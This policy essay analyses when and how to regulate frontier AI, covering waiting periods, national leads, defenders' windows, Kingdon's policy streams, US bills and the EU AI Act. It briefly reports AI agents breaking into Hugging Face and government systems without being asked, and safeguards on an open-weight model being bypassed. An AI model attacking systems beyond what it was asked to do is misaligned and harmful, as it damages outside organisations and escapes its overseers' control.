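In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls thinking that this made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause would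 have used up part of the lead and taught researchers little.

This is a good argument about research that needs capable models to study. It doesn't apply to securing data centres or training evaluators, which could begin without better models. But companies could have done that work without pausing, so the need for it is only a weak argument for the 2023 pause.

In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that the arguments for danger were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop, and that people who wanted a pause should start by finding better evidence. He expected to learn a lot over the next 12 to 18 months.

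By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet. He also thinks researchers now have plenty to do with extra time, since they can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

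If the lead shrank, waiting until 2026 left less time for safety work. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lead in hacking fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. Someone who planned to spend the whole lead on safety work would need each month of work to be about 1.5 times as useful in 2026 to make up for the delay. Each month probably was that much more useful, because there is much more to study in the newer models.

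### From the employees' letter to a waiting period

Others in the AI industry called for slower progress in 2026 before Amodei did. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would let governments slow AI later, even if nobody used them at first.

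Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law blocked such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

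*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The legislation would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and rules for pacing AI development generally. Amodei still opposes a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

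The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, according to the proposal quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A government agency could lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may extend it over time.

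### What a wait would use up

To see how much lead a wait can cost, suppose first that a law made the leading developers stop all work on new models for two or three months. The lead they would lose is

lead used = length of wait × (rival's speed − leader's speed)

where 1 is each side's normal speed and 0 is a complete stop. The leader's speed here is 0, so the result depends on the rival. This table shows how much lead would remain:

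| What rivals do | 3-month lead, 60-day wait | 3-month lead, 90-day wait | 7-month lead, 60-day wait | 7-month lead, 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 1 month | None | 5 months | 4 months |
| Slow to half speed | 2 months | 1.5 months | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| Stop too | 3 months | 3 months | 7 months | 7 months |

If rivals kept working, a leader three months ahead could pause for 60 days once and still be ahead, but not twice. At Parrack's estimate of relative research speed, it would need a little over two months of normal work to regain the 60 days lost in one pause.

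Rivals might slow down without any agreement. The essay *America First* speculates that slower progress at American companies would also slow open-weight models elsewhere, preserving the lead. This seems likely to the extent that rivals depend on copying, but the effect would be delayed because they could keep copying models that were already public until they caught up with them. Copying can shrink a lead to almost nothing, but a rival needs its own discoveries to get ahead.

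Amodei's waiting period would delay research less than a complete stop, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their research 25% faster, they would work at 80% of that faster speed while they waited, so a 60-day wait would set them back only about 12 days.

But the delays add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the rule in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Repeated 60-day waits delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and 14-day waits delayed it by 37. If rivals did not slow at all, the 126-day delay would exceed a three-month lead and use up about 60% of a seven-month one. The 37-day delay would use up about 40% of the three-month lead.

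Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a rule requiring waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with a lot of uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

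### Critics of spending the lead

Gould and Bostock point out that these delays fall well short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. But according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei's September essay argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If the lead is seven months at most, using all of it would still give them less than a year. The rest of the delay would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too.

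Lifland thinks even two years would be too little, because making the risk very small will take many years, and getting that much time requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then resume it slowly if negotiations failed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 85. The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, and there is little evidence on that.

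Parrack argues that the United States has room to go slower because its advantage shouldn't be measured in months of research. The country has about nine times China's compute, so its companies and military could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model. Slower work might also prevent accidents that would cause delays anyway, such as the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that together set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

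But if one side could get far ahead within a few months through recursive self-improvement, more copies of an inferior model would not be very reassuring. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei's reply to the China objection, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Bauschard doubts that a general lead in AI means much. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead matters militarily only if it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through hacking. Bauschard also worries that a very large American lead might prompt China to move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent. In that case, lengthening the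 lead to make room for caution would add a risk of conflict over Taiwan.

He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey China. The accusation is not quite fair, because the passage he quotes also lists alignment failures in Chinese projects as a danger.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies decide. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf thinks all of his proposals would benefit the company. Evaluators with desks at Anthropic might hope to be hired there at several times their current pay. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose large fines.

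The November essay proposes a partial remedy: mandatory evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models. A voluntary wait is still weak protection, because a company can end it as soon as a competitor gets close, which is when waiting would hurt the company most.

### The defenders' window

A lead can also give people outside the leading companies time to prepare. In cybersecurity, this time is the defenders' window, which runs from when trusted defenders get a new ability to find and exploit software flaws until attackers get it too. Defenders can use the window to repair their systems.

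Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was an attempt to create such a window. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks without help. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the timing fits Epoch AI's and AISI's measurements fairly well.

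The length of the window affects whether a technology favours attack or defence. Imagine that defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and can repair 1,500 a month. They can repair all of them in seven months, but if attackers catch up after four, 4,000 flaws will still be open. The same model would therefore help defenders more if the window were seven months and attackers more if it were four. This is a reason to consider the lead and the offence–defence balance together when deciding how to release a model.

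How a developer uses its lead also matters. If a company withholds a model for two months of testing while its rivals keep working, defenders lose two months of their window, or 3,000 repairs in this example. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it restricts only the use of a new model for AI research, so a company could give defenders access to the model on the first day.

After someone finds a security flaw, developers have to write a fix and users have to install it, but a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who hurry to publish fixes may therefore help attackers unless they can also get the updates to users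 quickly.

Lambert (2026) recounts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that so many critical vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". The disclosures badly stretched the specialists who respond to them. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet's software.

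Rivals can lengthen the window too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights. Defenders may therefore have longer than the three-month gap in general ability implies, but only while every developer of a strong open-weight model takes the same precaution. A window of a few months would help much less in biology, because human immune systems can't be updated like software and building up vaccine production takes far longer.

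### How long the atomic monopoly lasted

To plan how to use a lead, a government has to estimate how long it will last. The United States faced this problem after it built the first atomic bombs in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected.

| Forecast | Time until a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant, September 1944 | Three or four years for a capable country to reach the American position |
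| General Leslie Groves, head of the US bomb project, 1945 | Up to 20 years |
| Central Intelligence Group, October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| CIA, September 20, 1949 | The same |

An official who relied on the CIA's most probable date in July 1948 would have expected the monopoly to last another five years, but it lasted 14 months. The last forecast in the table came three weeks after the Soviet test, when American aircraft had already collected fallout from it.

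Groves had counted on uranium being a chokepoint. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best ore, but the Soviet Union found its own deposits and mined others in Eastern Europe. Soviet scientists also learned from a general account of how the bomb was made, which the US government published, and from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who supplied the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb copied that design closely. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved one to two years. Without it, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951, within the range forecast in 1946, so espionage alone could account for the error.

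Analysts can measure an AI lead more often, because they can test each model a rival publishes. But a country that stole a model's weights and used them in secret could close the gap without changing any public test score.

People who wanted to act before the American nuclear monopoly ended proposed very different policies. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, urged President Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling the bomb. He thought that whether the Soviets got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered less than whether they would be willing partners once they had it. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first, and the plan failed.

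Others considered force. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The monopoly gave the United States less power to compel other countries than such proposals relied on, since it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947.

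They were right that the window was closing, and sooner than the government believed. But a preventive war would have killed huge numbers of people to avert a nuclear war that did not follow when the monopoly ended. In the earlier worked example, an official with one last chance to act needed to be only 17% sure of the danger, because a mistake did a fifth as much harm as a correct decision did good. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct decision does good, the same formula requires the official to be 91% sure.

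## How political opportunities for AI policy open and close

A government can use its lead or chokepoints only while it has enough political support to act. The best-known account of when such support appears is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

Kingdon described three largely separate processes, or "streams" (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022, *Travelling Far and Wide*). In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem because a statistic worsens, a disaster happens or an existing programme fails. In the second, specialists write and combine proposals, and those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and capable of winning a majority. The third is politics, including changes in who holds office, what interest groups want and the apparent public mood. Major change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready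 proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Kingdon compared this to the launch window of a space flight, because anyone who misses it must wait until the alignment is right again. A window in the sense used so far requires more than a political opening, because a measure can have enough votes to pass when it would no longer work.

A worsening problem or a change in politics can create an opening, but a new proposal can't. Proposals usually exist already, and their supporters look for a problem to attach them to. For example, advocates had sought tighter chip controls for years before the spy scandal of November 2026 gave them an opening, even though the scandal provided no evidence about how fast AI will advance.

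More evidence does not necessarily produce agreement. Herweg and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which information can reduce, from ambiguity, when people can interpret the same facts in many ways. Everyone might agree on how much electricity a data centre uses and still disagree about whether AI is mainly a problem of household bills, lost jobs or dangerous models. A government that waits to learn could learn much more about AI and be no closer to passing a law.

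### What closes an opening

A crisis holds attention only briefly unless firmer evidence of the problem follows, according to Kingdon as summarized in *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa. People also move on when they fail to get a law or when they feel they have dealt with the problem, according to SuperSummary's guide to Kingdon's book. A weak measure can therefore end the pressure for a stronger one.

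Attention to AI safety faded after 2023. That year, OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, the European Union hurried to cover them in its AI Act, and governments met for the first AI Safety Summit, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* reports that members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. International meetings turned to investment and adoption, and the federal government began trying to stop states from regulating AI.

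Organised opposition can close an opening by making legislators afraid of losing their seats. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million into 68 congressional races over AI in the 2026 cycle. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future also lost its biggest bet on a competitive race in November. Its spending seems to have had little effect on election results, though it may have deterred legislators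 before those results were known.

Elections also reduce the time available to legislate. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the midterms was "essentially shut". Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing an AI law would be impossible before the election and probably in the weeks after it. Some senators tried to fast-track bills without a full debate, but Republican colleagues blocked two of them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

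A law that forbids other laws can keep an opportunity closed for much longer. In 2025 Republicans in the House put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into the president's tax bill. Amodei objected that AI was moving too fast for that and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Edwards, 2025). The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the freeze had passed, states could not have used AI laws to respond to any incident before 2035 unless Congress lifted it.

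### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast." Anthropic wanted companies to publish their safety policies and the results of risk tests, with some way for outsiders to verify them. It also wanted governments to give companies incentives to adopt effective policies. It doubted that Congress would act quickly enough and suggested state laws as a backstop.

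When the 18 months ended in April 2026, governments had done part of this. California and New York had passed transparency laws for the largest developers, and Amodei dates a similar law in Illinois to early 2026. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Congress had done very little. In December 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress also passed the defence act that month, with some provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI.

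If Anthropic meant that the political chance to regulate would disappear, it was wrong. That same April, it announced Mythos Preview, the model that could find and exploit software flaws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the White House then changed its stance, after months of dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. In June, two House members, one from each party, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. In September, California set up systems to certify AI evaluators and register auditors, a step towards the verification Anthropic had asked for in 2024.

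But Anthropic's sentence was about preventing risks before they appeared, and it holds up better when read that way. The company had warned in 2023 that models might pose real risks in hacking or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. Mythos Preview brought the hacking risk within that period, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months later. Laws against AI hacking that pass now will respond to a danger people have already seen. Amodei worried in June that even the actions policymakers had recently become willing to take were at least a year behind AI's progress.

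### From the break-in to three bills

The July break-in did not quickly lead to a federal law. In mid-September, Congress still had no consensus and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That month, he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

But new evidence kept attention on the problem. Lau and colleagues describe how an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, went viral. AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into or probed other organisations' systems, including, in OpenAI's case, US and Australian government websites. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that committed the companies to internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors, whose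 findings an independent committee would review.

The voluntary accord could have closed the opening by making the problem look solved. But on November 3 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton, who says voters were angry about high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and also mentions discontent with the administration's support for the AI industry. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

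In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside local contests, but that the election result made a strong federal law much more likely. If so, Congress may get its chance to regulate the most advanced models largely because voters were angry about other things. Legislators may then respond to the wrong problem. Newton points out that banning data centres would do little to make models safe, because developers can move them to another state or country.

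*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which the White House was trying to get rid of a year earlier.

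Passing any of them will still be hard. With 54 senators, Democrats would be six short of the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take 13 more senators and about 35 more House members than the Democrats would have. Even a bill that passed could take effect late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after enactment, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

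### OpenAI's case for an imperfect law

On September 9, before the accord and the election, OpenAI argued that policymakers had limited time to set up safeguards before AI outpaced the institutions that govern it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), compared their position to the defenders' window in cybersecurity. Because no first law would be perfect, he wrote, Congress should pass a serious one before it adjourned and strengthen it later. He considered waiting too long a greater risk than starting with a flawed law.

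Meanwhile, OpenAI backed four California bills. It had declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered after a jump in AI capabilities. Lehane argued that if states adopted similar safeguards, they could create a national standard in practice, which Congress could then write into federal law. California's governor signed at least three of the four bills that month.

The argument depends on whether Congress would improve the law later. If a modest law created an agency with expert staff and access to companies' models, a stronger law would be easier to write and enforce. But a modest law that satisfied the public and overrode state rules might be the last for years. Lehane's condition is that a bill should "materially raise the safety bar", but people could easily disagree about which bills do.

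Legislators also have reason to ask which imperfections OpenAI wants them to accept. Its president, Greg Brockman, is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, which wants federal law to override state laws. Lehane's essay supports state laws until Congress acts, so Brockman is funding a group whose position differs from OpenAI's public one.

Congress did not pass a frontier AI law in the three months after the essay, and the bills on offer became stronger, so in hindsight September was not the best moment to pass one. But Lehane could not have counted on stronger bills, because the Democrats won more seats than almost anyone had predicted. If the Republicans had won, supporters of regulation might have wished they had accepted a weaker bill.

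### Pressing now or preparing for a crisis

People who want AI regulation can campaign for a law now, or they can prepare a draft and wait for a crisis to make it popular.

An early campaign makes it more likely that rules will be in force before a disaster. Even a popular bill can take more than six months to pass. An agency then has to hire staff and write detailed rules, and companies need time to comply. If the whole process took two years and the campaign began only after a disaster, the public would spend those two years without the rules.

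Campaigns can fail through bad luck. In the summer of 2001 Congress was working on a patients' bill of rights, but after the attacks of September 11 its attention turned to national security. A public defeat can also make the next attempt harder. When California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, politicians elsewhere could take it as a sign that the case for regulation was weak. And if one party acts alone, its opponents may undo the measure when they take power, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI.

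Kingdon's account gives good reasons to prepare drafts in advance. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can write a good law from scratch. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could introduce it within seven weeks because they had already published the longer draft. Drafting is also easy to reverse, since an unpassed bill is not a commitment and its sponsors can revise it as they learn more.

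Relying on a crisis is much riskier. The first serious incident might do permanent damage, or the danger might grow without any incident that the public notices. A crisis might also involve a different danger from the one a draft bill addresses. For instance, a bill about testing new models before release would do little to stop someone from attacking hospitals with a model whose weights were already public.

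Officials under pressure may also do whatever is fastest. In 2020 the governments of the United Kingdom cancelled school exams because of COVID-19 and used statistical models to adjust the grades teachers had estimated. When the results caused outrage in August, they dropped the adjustments within days. *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK* analyses these events as two openings in quick succession, in which policymakers responded quickly but did not solve the problem. Anthropic similarly warned in 2024 that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation" of AI that held back progress without preventing harm.

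Officials who have prepared for a disaster can avoid responding to it with a bad law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that opportunities can close before there is enough evidence for workable solutions. State laws can provide some of that evidence. If California's system for certifying evaluators works badly, Congress can find out before it copies the system nationally.

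Advocates for most bills can campaign for a text now and keep it ready if they lose. They have to choose when someone offers a weak law in exchange for giving up stronger ones, as the draft Great American AI Act did in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Six months later, three bills offered federal oversight without that concession. Holding out improved the terms in this case, but no federal audits were in force during those six months, and there may be none for many more months.

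### How often openings return

Anyone who missed the political opening around the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 waited about two and a half years for another. It came in April 2026, when Mythos Preview changed the debate in Washington, and new incidents and the election have since widened it. AI seems likely to keep producing such openings, because each new generation of models can do things that alarm people.

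Two openings are too few to estimate how often openings occur, and the second resulted in large part from an election about other issues. Neither has yet led to a federal law on frontier AI. Social media is a discouraging precedent. Newton recalls that the debate over it that began after the 2016 election never led to meaningful regulation by Congress, and that judges and juries have done most of the regulating instead.

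Claims that a political window is closing deserve some scepticism, particularly when it is unclear which window is meant. Everett and Gold were right that Congress would not pass an AI safety law before the midterms, but seven weeks after their article, the prospects for passing one in 2027 were better than ever. It is much easier to predict a deadline for one session of Congress than a date after which no government will be willing to act.

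When political support returns, however, it does not restore what a government lost in the meantime. The next Congress may be more willing to restrict chips than any before it, but it can't take back the chips that Chinese companies already have. AI progress that alarms legislators can also leave them less time to act. Mythos Preview made Washington take AI hacking seriously, but it gave defenders a window of only about five months.

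Window survival, s, therefore depends on both whether a government will have the votes and whether the measure would still work. If these are independent, s is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of having the votes in three years. As in the earlier example, a chip ban has an 80% chance each year of remaining useful, or 90% with stricter controls on chipmaking equipment. A testing law would work equally well whenever it passed.

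| Measure | Chance of having the votes | Chance that it would still work | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing law | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Chip ban | 80% | 51% | 41% |
| Chip ban with stricter equipment controls | 80% | 73% | 58% |

If we ignore any harm during the wait, a government in the worked example with full learning should act now when s is below 53%. It could therefore wait on the testing law but should impose the chip ban now unless it first tightens the equipment controls.

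## What goes wrong when rules come too early or too late

The date a law passes affects how well it works. We left this out when we compared a testing law with a chip ban, because we assumed the testing law would work equally well whenever it passed. Legislators who write a law early have to guess which risks will matter and how to measure them. If they guess badly, companies spend money on the wrong precautions, which small firms can least afford, and the law's supporters use up goodwill they may need later. If legislators wait, they know more, but by then some of the harm has happened and, as Collingridge warned, whole industries may depend on the practice that caused it.

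California and the European Union wrote rules for the most capable AI models before those models had done serious damage. California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt, and the EU has postponed much of its law.

### California's first attempt

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It aimed to stop people from using powerful models to cause "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions if someone had spent at least $10 million on them (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

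California's vetoed AI safety bill would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut a model down completely before they started training it, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. They would then have had to test the model before release, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

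Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but objected to how the bill chose its targets. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so a law about large models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

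The complaint about settings is not very convincing for this bill. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if its owner sells it as a writing assistant. The complaint about size is better. Legislators like training compute as a measure because a developer knows it in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate over time. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ calculations in September 2024 would take only a ninth as many two years later, and a model with the same dangerous ability would fall outside the law. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold.

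The bill's supporters thought delay was the greater risk. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

### What the extra year taught

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It lists what had changed in the nine months since the veto.

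Some later evidence supported Newsom's objection to the compute threshold in SB 1047. Developers had learned to improve a model by using more compute when it answers questions, as well as when they train it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used this method to build R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. By the usual estimate, DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. The bill would therefore have missed a model close to the frontier, although nobody had shown that R1 could cause critical harm.

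Other evidence supported the bill. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on a test of their own subject. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These were large general models of the kind SB 1047 targeted, rather than the small specialised ones Newsom had worried about.

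Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. CalMatters had described SB 53 in March 2025 as a scaled-down version of Wiener's earlier bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, with redactions | The same |
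| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Release | Not if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit, but developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

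The new evidence explains little of this. SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised, but it also counts compute from later rounds of training and has a state department review the definition every year. It dropped the limits on release just as the evidence of danger was growing. It also dropped the audits, even though Bommasani and colleagues considered outside evaluation one of the most important ways to check what companies disclose. Over the year, Wiener probably learned more about what the governor and the industry would accept than about AI.

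No disaster of the kind SB 1047 described happened during the year, so what Calvin called Newsom's gamble succeeded, though one good outcome doesn't show that the decision was sound. The main loss was the experience auditors would have gained under SB 1047 by spending 2026 finding out which checks were useful. Instead, California set up its systems for certifying evaluators and registering auditors that September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

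### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, with bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, and strict conditions on high-risk ones, such as hiring. A large language model doesn't fit this scheme well, because the same model can write poems or sort job applications.

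The Council and the European Parliament were still working on the AI Act when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They then added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Every provider of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

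The chapter has applied since August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The rules for high-risk uses, which legislators had been planning since 2021, are much further behind. Companies need technical standards that specify how to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk rules should have begun, and the others are still in progress.

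The Commission proposed a delay on November 19, 2025, as recorded in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament approved it the following June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments took effect on July 27, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes, which was six days before the original deadline. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates:

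| Part of the Act | Original start | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Begins December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products | August 2027 | Begins August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent | Not in the 2024 Act | In force since December 2, 2026 |

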